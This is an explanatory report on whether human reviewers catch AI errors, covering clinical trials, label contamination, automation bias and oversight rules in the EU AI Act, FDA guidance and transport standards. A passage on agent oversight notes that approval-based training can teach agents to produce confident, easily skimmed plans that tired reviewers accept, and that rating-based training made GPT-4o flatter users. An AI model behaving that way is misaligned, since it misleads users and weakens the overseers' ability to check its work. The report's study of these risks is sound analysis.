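No test set contains everything a system will encounter, so the National Academies regard monitoring and retraining as necessary for systems used in open surroundings such as public roads. If a new kind of vehicle appears, for example, the system first has to detect that the vehicle is unfamiliar. People then collect and label images of it, some for training and others for testing. Engineers retrain the vision model and change the driving software so that the car responds sensibly to the new vehicle. The fix can still fail, as Waymo's did in construction zones.

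Each update also weakens the evidence from earlier tests, because the rule of three strictly applies only to one unchanged system. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Fortune's Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so today's cars may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles. Waymo pools its versions because each one alone has too few miles for reliable comparisons. This is reasonable if every version is at least as safe as the last, and the tests before each release have to establish that.

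Labels collected after release can also repeat the model's mistakes, because the people who supply them may have followed the model. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) examined an AI tool that advised clinicians in African primary care. The tool fully removed a risk present in the clinician's first notes in 118 patient visits, but it made actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. If developers later used the final notes as labels, some of the tool's mistakes would be treated as correct.

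A model can look better than it is when it is tested against records that its own output influenced. Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease, and a model finds 900 of them. Doctors follow the model in 60 of the 100 cases it missed and record those patients as healthy. The records now contain 940 patients with the disease, so the model's detection rate appears to be 95.7% (900 of 940) instead of 90%. If developers retrain the model on these records, it learns to keep missing patients like those 60.

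Developers can limit how much the model's advice contaminates the labels by saving what the clinician wrote before seeing it, along with the advice and the model version. Later outcomes also help, although the model influences them whenever its advice changes the treatment. The cleanest labels come from a second clinician who judges a random sample of cases without seeing the model's answer or the first clinician's notes.

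The sample has to be large. A hospital that sets aside 5% of 100,000 visits gets 5,000 clean labels. If 1% of patients have the disease, about 50 of those labels are positive, and a model that misses 10% of cases will miss about five. Five misses in 50 are compatible with a true miss rate from about 3% to 22%.

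## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

A person who reviews a model's answers corrects some of its errors but also spoils some of its correct answers. Suppose the model errs on a share p of cases. If the reviewer corrects a share d of those errors and wrongly overturns a share f of the correct answers, the remaining error rate is

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f.

If a model is wrong in 1% of cases, it makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases. A reviewer who corrects 60% of those errors but wrongly overturns 0.5% of the 9,900 correct answers fixes 60 errors and introduces about 50. That leaves about 90 errors, so review lowers the error rate from 1% to about 0.9%.

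Review reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they add, that is, if pd is greater than (1 − p)f. This condition becomes harder to meet as models improve. If the model errs on only 0.5% of 10,000 cases and the reviewer performs as before, the reviewer corrects 30 errors and adds about 50, so the total rises from 50 to 70. That may still be a good trade if the corrected errors are missed cancers and the new ones are needless recalls, but it is a very bad one if the reviewer prevents needless recalls and adds missed cancers.

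To measure d, researchers need cases in which the model is wrong and somebody knows the right answer. Good models produce few such cases, so experimenters often make up the errors.

### A heart-sound model that gradually failed

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in tests, but they had edited its advice so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that the system was malfunctioning.

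The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Half of them had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, a technique called cognitive forcing. Their first answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so the AI's advice was making them worse, not harder recordings. On the last ten recordings, this group scored 52%, while the group that saw the advice first scored 65%.

These results give a rough idea of d and f. When the AI was always wrong, the physicians were 58% accurate, so they rejected 58% of its errors. On the first ten recordings, the AI alone would have scored 90%, but the physicians scored 81% with its help. They must therefore have rejected between about 10% and 21% of its correct answers, depending on how many of its errors they caught.

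Only six of the 48 physicians mentioned unprompted that the AI was failing. When the researchers asked directly, 18 said they had noticed. Average trust in the AI fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale as the AI went from nearly always right to always wrong. The physicians' confidence in their own first answers fell sooner, although those answers had not got worse. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians blamed themselves for disagreements with the AI.

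Almost half the participants had no professional experience, although adjusting for experience did not change the results. Participants had no patient to examine, and a real model would rarely fail so quickly or completely. The trial is good evidence that trained people can miss a failing model, but weaker evidence of how many errors a cardiologist would catch in routine practice.

### When patients' recoveries contradict the AI

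*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether feedback exposes a bad model in two online experiments with 223 people who said they were doctors. Each participant saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive. The participant decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

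The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct effectiveness rating was 50 out of 100. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect.

| Drug and AI label | Share treated | Doctors' average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
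| Effective drug, "less sensitive" | 56% | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug, "highly sensitive" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug, "less sensitive" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

By following the AI's labels, doctors missed some of the evidence that the labels were wrong. In the first experiment, the average doctor treated 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and so saw only three go untreated. In the "less sensitive" group, where doctors often tried both treating and not treating, their average rating was almost exactly right. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in the second experiment doctors left about 19 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated, saw most of them recover, and still gave the useless drug nearly half the maximum rating.

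The doctors knew nothing about the disease and had no reason to think the AI was untested, so going along with it at first was arguably sensible, as Vinas and colleagues concede. This justifies the early treatment decisions better than the ratings, which the doctors gave after seeing all 60 outcomes. The AI caused the gap of about 20 points between the two kinds of patient, but without a group that saw no labels, the study cannot show whether some doctors would have overrated the useless drug anyway.

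### Breast screening with AI and fewer readings

Results from breast screening are much better. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening by two radiologists or to screening with AI support. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the AI sent high-risk examinations to two radiologists and the rest to one, and gave the radiologists decision support. About 90% of examinations went to a single radiologist.

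*Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a trial in which radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% less reading. A screening programme can also find more cancers by picking up harmless ones, so the trial's main measure was interval cancers, those that appear between screening rounds. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The true difference could be anything from 35% fewer to 18% more, which narrowly rules out the 20% increase the trial had set as its limit. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both cases. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

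Routine screening has produced similar results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes a German study of 463,094 women in which screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. The share of women recalled was almost the same.

MASAI cannot be used to measure how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught, because no group in the trial used the AI alone. It does show that a well-designed combination of human and machine can outperform two people, probably in part because people and machines miss different cancers. In Norwegian data, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that an AI had given its highest score to about 45% of interval cancers, which the human readers had not detected. But a high score only helps if somebody acts on it, and the London readers who arbitrated for Google's model dismissed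 most of its correct flags on cancers that human readers had missed.

Other clinical studies are mostly favourable too. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 of them in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* and classed 121 as positive, including 76 of the 87 that directly compared clinicians with and without AI. But "positive" could mean that the work was faster or that clinicians liked the tool. Of 26 studies on treatment decisions, only four measured patient outcomes.

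Most of these comparisons also measure whether clinicians do better with AI than without it, which doesn't show whether they catch its errors. A clinician who copied an excellent model's answers would do better with AI while catching none of its errors.

### Clinics where the AI checks the clinician

At sixteen clinics in and around Nairobi, the machine reviews the human's work, reversing the usual roles. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and works without a doctor in the room. As the officer types notes, OpenAI's GPT-4o reads them and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with advice. Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer named Njeri who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri credits the tool and says that on any other day the child would have gone home.

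Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly gave a generative AI decision support tool to 52 of 103 clinical officers, who between them saw 9,691 patients. Family doctors then graded the notes from 2,000 visits. Officers with the tool had 1.7 times the odds of a better grade for both diagnosis and treatment plan. The tool cost four cents per patient, less than it saved on antibiotics.

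Patients whose officer had the tool did not clearly do better. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of them and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the estimate favoured the tool, but the uncertainty around it ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

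The weak point was the officers' response to red alerts. The doctors judged 92% of the advice in 1,000 red alerts safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe. The officers followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The doctors thought 716 of these decisions were unjustified. Since so little of the advice was unsafe, most of the unjustified decisions were probably failures to act on good advice.

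One advantage of running the check automatically is that it reaches clinicians who are wrong but too confident to ask for feedback. With an earlier version, described in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), clinicians had to click a button to get feedback. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* found that they did so in 47% of visits, and that some skipped it because they felt sure of themselves.

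Clinicians also let many of a tool's mistakes through. In the African primary-care study described earlier, they kept only about 42% of its harmful recommendations out of the final notes.

### AI alone against AI with a person

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments on many kinds of task. According to the summary in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary), a moderate gain. But they did slightly worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The loss was greatest in decision-making tasks.

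An organisation doesn't always know in advance whether the AI, the person or the pair will perform best, so using the pair can be a reasonable hedge. Where the AI is known to be better, the result suggests that adding a reviewer may worsen performance. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a later analysis of 52 clinical studies, which also found that teams outperformed both of their members less often than expected.

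In a trial that Sánchez reports, doctors working through written cases scored 74% without AI and 76% with access to GPT-4. They gained almost nothing from that access, even though GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Playford, Brescacin and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, found something similar with heart ultrasound scans. The AI identified all 100 cases of a severely narrowed valve, but five cardiologists diagnosed no more of them with its help than without it. They did agree with one another more often, work faster and refer more patients for further tests. (Staff of an AI company, Echo IQ, took part in the study.)

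People can also be bad at choosing when to disagree. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 diagnoses from ear images, then saw the AI's answers and could change their own. They corrected 384 wrong answers and changed 46 right answers to wrong ones. When clinicians initially disagreed with the AI, they were right 96% of the time if they then accepted its answer and 32% of the time if they rejected it.

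In breast screening, adding a radiologist to AI seems to catch slightly more cancers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in the ScreenTrustCAD study, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and AI alone found 2% fewer, though both differences could be due to chance.

The strongest evidence that reviewers catch errors comes from intensive care. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first tested an AI on the records of 6,928 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its recommendations were better than the original doctors' decisions overall but much worse in complex cases. They then gave 228 critical care physicians six complex decisions, with the AI's imperfect advice in one of three forms. Physicians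 who got a plain recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the AI.

So reviewers can help a lot where a model is weak but very little where it is strong. Developers have since replaced GPT-4 and many of the other models in these studies with better ones, which leaves reviewers fewer errors to catch and more correct answers they could wrongly change. To justify reviewing a current model's output, a team would have to measure d and f again on the kinds of cases it plans to refer.

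### Why reviewers miss errors

A reviewer may repeat a model's error because of automation bias, or may make the same mistake independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* compared consultations in which doctors saw a wrong AI diagnosis with ones in which it was hidden from them. Doctors who saw the wrong diagnosis gave the same one in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When it was hidden, they still gave the same one in 19 of 47 (40%). Automation bias accounts for at most the 17-point difference, which could be due to chance. The remaining 40% were presumably cases that misled both doctor and machine. Telling doctors to be more sceptical won't help in those cases, but another test or a second look at the patient might.

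Attention also fades when errors are rare. If a model errs once in 1,000 cases and a reviewer checks 50 a day, the reviewer sees one error every 20 working days on average, with no alarm to flag it. Safety drivers in self-driving cars have the same difficulty. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the idea to Bainbridge, who in 1983 described an "irony of automation": the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

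There is less evidence on time pressure. Strong and colleagues found a few studies in which clinicians relied too heavily on AI when they were short of time, and the median consultation in the Nairobi trial lasted just 11 minutes. But most physicians in the heart-sound trial missed the failure even though they could replay each recording as often as they liked, so giving reviewers more time is not enough if they see no reason to use it.

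Doctors' own skill may also decline. In a colonoscopy trial that Sánchez describes, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. In another study, doctors' detection rate in examinations done without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI routinely. This is a single before-and-after comparison, so different patients or heavier workloads could explain part of the fall. If the decline in skill is real, a hospital whose AI breaks down would have to rely on doctors who detect fewer adenomas than they did before it introduced AI.

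Reviewers often lack independent information. Someone who sees only a scan and the model's output can catch an error only by reading the scan better than the model did. A doctor at the bedside can also ask about symptoms, check old records or order a blood test, any of which might show that the output is wrong. Reviewers in the heart-sound trial could do none of this, which may have lowered d.

Doctors may also go along with the AI to protect themselves from liability. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) cites American experiments in which lay jurors were more likely to hold doctors liable who had rejected an AI's recommendation. A doctor who expects this might accept advice that looks slightly wrong.

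### Which remedies work

Requiring people to judge a case before they see the machine's answer is one of the most popular remedies, and Mitchell and colleagues list it. It should prevent anchoring, which also affects people who label data from a machine's draft, but it did not improve accuracy in the heart-sound trial. The clinical studies summarised in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* also favoured considering the AI's output alongside one's own assessment over handing the case from person to AI or from AI to person.

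Recording the physician's first answer could still help detect a failing AI. If a physician working alone classifies 75% of heart sounds correctly and an AI classifies 90% correctly, they will disagree on about 30% of recordings, assuming their errors are independent. If the AI is always wrong, they will disagree on 75%. A simple program that counted disagreements would have caught the failure that 42 of the 48 physicians did not mention. Schlicker and colleagues similarly suggest that hospitals and developers, who can track many cases, may be better placed than a busy doctor to spot a malfunction. A mild decline would be much harder to detect, since a fall in the AI's accuracy from 90% to 85% raises disagreement only from 30% to 32.5%.

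Keeping the two judgements separate until the end has better support. In one part of ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Any examination above a set AI score went to a joint conference, even if both radiologists had passed it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than two readers alone. The radiologists could not copy the AI or rely on it to skip easy-looking cases. But both radiologists still have to read every mammogram, and the conference can still dismiss a correct flag.

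Explanations have a mixed record. Among the studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 38 reported that explanations or confidence scores made the AI easier to interpret and diagnoses more accurate, while 22 found that some formats added mental effort or made people trust the AI too much. Explanations probably help more when the reader can check them. A box around a suspected fracture shows the reader where to look for evidence, while a confident paragraph mostly adds claims the reader has to take on trust. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* supports this for chest X-rays, although a quarter of the AI's recommendations in that experiment were wrong, far more than a reviewer would normally see.

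Training helps novices use a tool, according to several studies in the same review. It is less clear whether training protects them from the tool's errors. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice misled doctors even though they had been trained in how AI works and where it fails.

The form of the advice matters too, and less prescriptive advice can lead to worse decisions, even though it might seem to leave doctors freer to reason. In the sepsis experiment, physicians who received one kind of less prescriptive advice chose the best treatment 42.9% of the time, compared with 56.3% for those who got a plain recommendation. Sivaraman and colleagues think that a definite proposal, even a poor one, prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessment.

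Planting errors is a direct way to measure d. If a reviewer catches 60 of 100 planted errors, d is probably between 50% and 70%. Employers can also use planted errors to set labellers' pay. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers who miss them could be given a break, a different task or retraining. Planting errors also makes errors more common, which may keep reviewers alert. In a working clinic, though, somebody has to remove every planted error before it affects a patient.

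Mitchell and colleagues also recommend limits on session length, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. These precautions are sensible if the colonoscopy result is right, but that study measured a loss of skill and did not test a way to prevent it. Managers could also watch for reviewers who approve cases faster and faster or never disagree with the machine. Mitchell and colleagues admit that the data would also serve as workplace surveillance. Reviewers who know that their manager counts disagreements can also disagree with a few cases just to raise the count.

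### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues claim more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer." They are concerned with AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks in many steps, such as editing files or making payments. The user gives an agent a goal and then has to approve its actions, but the agent produces plans, messages and results faster than anyone can read them. After enough routine approvals, people stop looking closely at what they approve. They also stop doing the underlying work, and so lose the knowledge they need to judge it.

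Training could make errors harder for reviewers to catch. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, an agent can learn to write short, confident, easily skimmed plans that a tired person will accept, even if it has no aim of deceiving anyone. The same thing happened on a smaller scale when users' thumbs-up ratings helped train GPT-4o to flatter them.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines is a poor guide to how they will handle agents, because an agent acts instead of returning a page for the user to judge. They also doubt that better logs and explanations will be enough, because reading them takes attention that reviewers no longer have. They question whether better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary, since much of the training for such models relies on human ratings, which have the same weaknesses.

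Their argument is plausible, but much of the evidence for it is indirect: users' accounts of boredom, studies of chatbots and coding tools, and brain measurements of people writing essays with AI. None of this evidence compares how many of an agent's errors the same person catches after a month of supervising it and after a year. The fall in colonoscopy detection comes closest, but it concerns a single visual task.

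People still catch errors that machines make. The sepsis physicians improved greatly on the bad advice they received, and the physicians in the heart-sound trial rejected more than half of the answers from a model that was always wrong. These findings don't refute Mitchell and colleagues, because many of the reviewers had learned medicine before AI tools were common. Their skill may fade, or students who always work with AI may never acquire it. Only measurements of unaided performance over several years could settle that.

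Organisations can ask people to approve less. Suppose an agent requests approval 200 times a day and two of the requests, or 1%, are dangerous. If the agent may take routine actions without approval and asks only about payments, deletions and other serious steps, the reviewer might see ten requests, including the two dangerous ones, and have time to study each. Mitchell and colleagues recommend limits of this kind. The limits work only if somebody has correctly listed the serious steps in advance, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list everything an agent might do wrong.

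## What laws and safety standards require

Like most rules in this field, the European Union's AI Act regulates how companies build a model, what they tell its users, and what power those users have over it. No article of the Act sets the share of a model's errors that a human reviewer has to catch.

The rules also differ in legal force. A company that breaks a binding law can face a fine or a sales ban. Guidance explains how a regulator interprets the law, but a company may comply with the law in another way. Engineers write voluntary standards through bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). These standards are binding only if a law or contract requires them, but following an officially recognised one is often the easiest way to show that a product is legal.

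### Which systems are high-risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its rules on data, accuracy and oversight cover only high-risk systems. Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk for two reasons. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under certain EU product laws and needs an outside body's assessment before sale, as many medical devices do. Its purpose may also be listed in Annex III, which the law firm Arthur Cox says covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic practices.

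A company can exempt its system from the Annex III list if it judges that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because the system only improves work that a person has already finished. The company must document this judgement and register the system. Systems that profile people are always high-risk.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, clarified that a safety component is a part that is meant to prevent or reduce danger, or whose failure would endanger people or property. Software that only speeds up a packing line is not a safety component unless its failure could swing the line's robot arm into a worker. What the maker calls the software does not matter. The Commission has also drafted *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, with examples. They were due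 by February 2026, but the Commission was still consulting on the draft in July.

The Act's articles on data, accuracy and oversight do not apply directly to cars, aircraft and trains, which fall under a separate group of product laws. Each sector's own rules are supposed to include those requirements instead. The amendment moved machinery into the same group and obliges the Commission to add matching requirements to the machinery law by August 2028. The binding details for much of transport and heavy industry will come from sector rules that are still unfinished.

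### When the EU rules apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply to the uses in Annex III in August 2026 and to regulated products a year later. The amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. As of December 2026, the requirements on data, accuracy and oversight are not yet binding.

Companies that supply or use AI must already support their staff's "AI literacy", although the amended text does not require them to guarantee any particular level of it.

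A manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit before the deadline can keep selling the same design without complying until it makes a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption keeps working equipment on the market, but it also gives manufacturers a reason to leave an old model unchanged, even if distribution shift has made it worse.

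### Data, labels and accuracy

*Article 10* covers training, validation and testing data. Developers must have suitable procedures for collecting, labelling and cleaning the data. They must also state what they assume it measures and check it for gaps and for biases that could affect health and safety. The data must be representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". It must also suit the place of use, so mammograms from one country may not be enough for a model sold in another.

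The article does not specify a number of labellers, a minimum kappa or a method of adjudication. A dataset labelled almost entirely by one surgeon is not automatically unlawful, but the developer would have to defend it as appropriate to the system's purpose.

An authority might also want to know whether people really did the labelling. McClune (2026), in the Next Web opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you*, cites a 404 Media report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for letting AI do the work.

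Checking a model for bias can require sensitive data. To find out whether a model misses more cancers in one ethnic group, a developer needs to know patients' ethnicity, but EU privacy law normally restricts the use of that information. The amended Act allows developers to use such data for this purpose if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias, or earlier if its retention period ends.

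Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout a system's life but gives no minimum. The provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must state in the instructions the system's accuracy and the measure used. The choice of measure matters because, if 1% of patients have a disease, a model that labels every patient healthy is 99% accurate but misses every case.

The article also requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that a model's biased outputs become its later inputs, for instance when clinical notes repeat the model's mistakes.

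Some of these duties may be reduced for products such as medical devices. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product laws give equal protection, so that companies need not meet both sets of requirements.

### Oversight in use

*Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system safely. The oversight must match the risk and the system's autonomy. The article does not require people to check every output, so it would not by itself stop a model from replacing one of two readers in breast screening.

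Article 14 names automation bias but only requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. Awareness is a weak defence, since in a trial described earlier, wrong advice misled doctors trained in how AI works and where it fails. A provider might try to satisfy this clause with a warning in the manual, but an authority could reply that the article also requires effective oversight and ask for evidence of it.

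Article 26 adds duties for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital would break this rule if it told a junior doctor to supervise a model but never let the doctor overrule it. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has published a non-binding guideline that goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph.

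The Act's strictest human check is for remote biometric identification, such as using cameras to identify a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The second check adds little when a lookalike fools both people, as when two labellers make the same mistake.

Separate checks stop the second person from copying the first, but both may still trust the machine too much. EU or national lawmakers can also waive the two-person rule if they consider it disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a wrong match can deprive someone of their liberty.

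### What the FDA expects of medical devices

In the United States, most medical devices that could do serious harm need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale. That requirement is binding, but most of the agency's expectations specific to AI are in guidance documents. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA as saying that these documents do not create legally enforceable responsibilities. A company that ignores the guidance still risks a slow review or a refusal.

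The broadest document on AI devices is a 67-page FDA draft. It covers the whole life of a product, according to *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025). FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed the final version among the lower-priority documents planned for the year ending September 2026.

The draft recommends that applicants explain how they established the reference standard. If clinicians decided the correct answers, the applicant should report the clinicians' qualifications, how they settled disagreements and how much their judgements varied. Test data should be independent of the development data, for example from other hospitals. These recommendations are far more specific than the AI Act's article on data, but an applicant may justify a different approach.

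In 2021 the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. The regulators ask developers to keep training and test data separate, and to focus on how well the human and the AI perform as a team rather than on the model alone.

US federal regulation requires evidence of joint performance for one type of device, software that helps doctors find and diagnose abnormalities in medical images. Under 21 CFR 892.2090, the maker must test the software alone and also show that the intended kind of reader does better with it than without it. The AI Act has no such explicit requirement. As with many of the clinical studies described earlier, passing the US test doesn't show that readers catch the model's errors.

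### Permission for future changes

The FDA has issued final guidance on planned changes to AI devices. It published a version in December 2024 (RAPS, 2024) and reissued it in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*.

With such a plan, a manufacturer gets permission for future changes when it first applies. The plan lists the changes, describes how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make any change that follows the approved plan without a new application. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in 2022.

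For a breast-screening model, a plan might let the manufacturer reset the threshold when a clinic buys new X-ray machines. It could specify how many local mammograms the manufacturer must test the new threshold on first, and forbid releasing any version that finds fewer cancers. Using the model to read a different kind of scan would be a new use and need a new application. A good plan also provides fresh test cases for each update, to avoid overfitting to the old ones.

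Similarly, the AI Act lets the provider of a system that keeps learning describe planned changes in its first assessment, and those changes then do not trigger another assessment. By September 2027, the Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring systems after release.

### Aviation, roads and industry

Four documents show how safety engineers are adapting their methods to machine learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper in 2024 on systems that assist people or work alongside them. ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. UL 4600, from the American standards body UL, covers vehicles and other products that work without a human driver. ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report on AI and safety functions in any industry.

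| Document | Status | Evidence | Role of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper | Guidance | Defined operating domain, checks on data and labels, tests on independent data, human-factors studies | Pilots or controllers work with the system, with authority that depends on its level |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Safety requirements for the AI and its data, tests, and an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable | Mostly as developers and checkers |
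| UL 4600 | Voluntary | A safety case covering the whole system and its later operation | Independent assessors, and road users whom the system must protect |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technical report, with no requirements | Describes risks and possible methods of showing safety | Mostly as engineers who choose and combine safeguards |

Engineers cannot trace each safety requirement to a piece of code in a learned model. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore looks for evidence in the data and the training process, an approach it calls "learning assurance". Its concept paper covers two levels of system. At level 1, the system helps a person who makes the decisions. At level 2, it takes some decisions and actions itself while a person supervises or shares the work. EASA left more independent systems for later. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications based on this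 work, a step towards formal rules.

Aviation can rely on trained staff with a defined job, but a driverless taxi has no driver to take over, so under UL 4600 the developer has to make a safety case for the whole system. According to the National Academies, this covers design decisions, risk assessments, tests and safeguards, with evidence for each claim. For example, a developer might claim that its car stops for people crossing at night and cite 3,000 tests without a failure. By the rule of three, these show with about 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, but only for the kinds of crossing tested. An assessor who knew that the pedestrian in the Uber crash was pushing a bicycle would ask how many of the tests included someone doing the same.

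UL 4600 sets no pass mark or minimum mileage. This makes it suitable for technology that changes quickly, but the result depends heavily on how good the assessor is.

ISO/PAS 8800 covers the learned component in more detail. It treats a dataset much like a safety-related part, with its own requirements, design, checks and maintenance. Labelling errors therefore belong in the safety analysis. For example, a team would ask what the car might do if labellers had missed half the cyclists in the training images, and then how to find such errors.

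ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts AI technologies into three groups: those that can meet existing safety standards, those that need extra safeguards, and those that have no accepted way to show they are safe. It also discusses using non-AI safety functions to keep AI-controlled machines safe. The floor mat in the earlier example works this way, cutting power to the robot arm without relying on the model or a human reviewer.

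### The case against oversight rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some forbid fully automated decisions, while others protect an official's discretion or require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all of them rely on people being able to provide this oversight, although the evidence suggests that people often cannot.

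Green argues that such a policy can do more harm than having none. A government that would hesitate to let a flawed algorithm decide alone may approve it because an official makes the final decision. Suppose a regulator accepts a model that errs in 5% of cases, expecting reviewers to catch 90% of the errors and leave errors in only 0.5% of cases. If reviewers catch only 58%, as the physicians did when the heart-sound model was always wrong, errors remain in 2.1% of cases, more than four times the rate the regulator expected.

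When a decision goes wrong, the vendor and the agency can blame the official who approved it. In an example from outside government, the Uber crash in Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The AI Act requires deployers to choose overseers with competence, training and authority, and it provides for fines on companies that don't. McClune's related complaint that nobody specifies who the human in the loop is, how to do the job or how to enforce the rule therefore goes too far, though the Act does leave open how an inspector would recognise effective oversight.

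One reply to Green is that a person can be useful without catching individual errors. To reset the model's thresholds, the London screening team needed a record of what the model was doing and the power to change it, but didn't need to spot a mistake on any particular mammogram. A stop button serves the same purpose, as long as someone is watching the right figures and does not get into trouble for pressing it.

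A named person also gives a patient or benefits claimant someone to appeal to, who may know facts that the model never received. Without a named person, a complaint can pass between the hospital, the software company and the model's supplier. The named person is most useful if they can withdraw the system. A junior employee who approves 200 outputs a day will get the blame for errors but can do little about their cause.

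These replies support keeping a person in charge, but they do not show that reviewers will catch a bad model's errors. The AI Act partly reflects this by requiring human oversight in addition to its data and accuracy requirements, especially to address the risks that remain once those are met. But because the Act sets no minimum accuracy, a provider can still be tempted to rely on the overseer to catch errors.

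### Requiring measured performance

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and give evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the proposal. Regulators of medicine and transport could ask for similar evidence. A company would test the model alone, people alone, and the two together on the same cases, and report false negatives and false positives separately.

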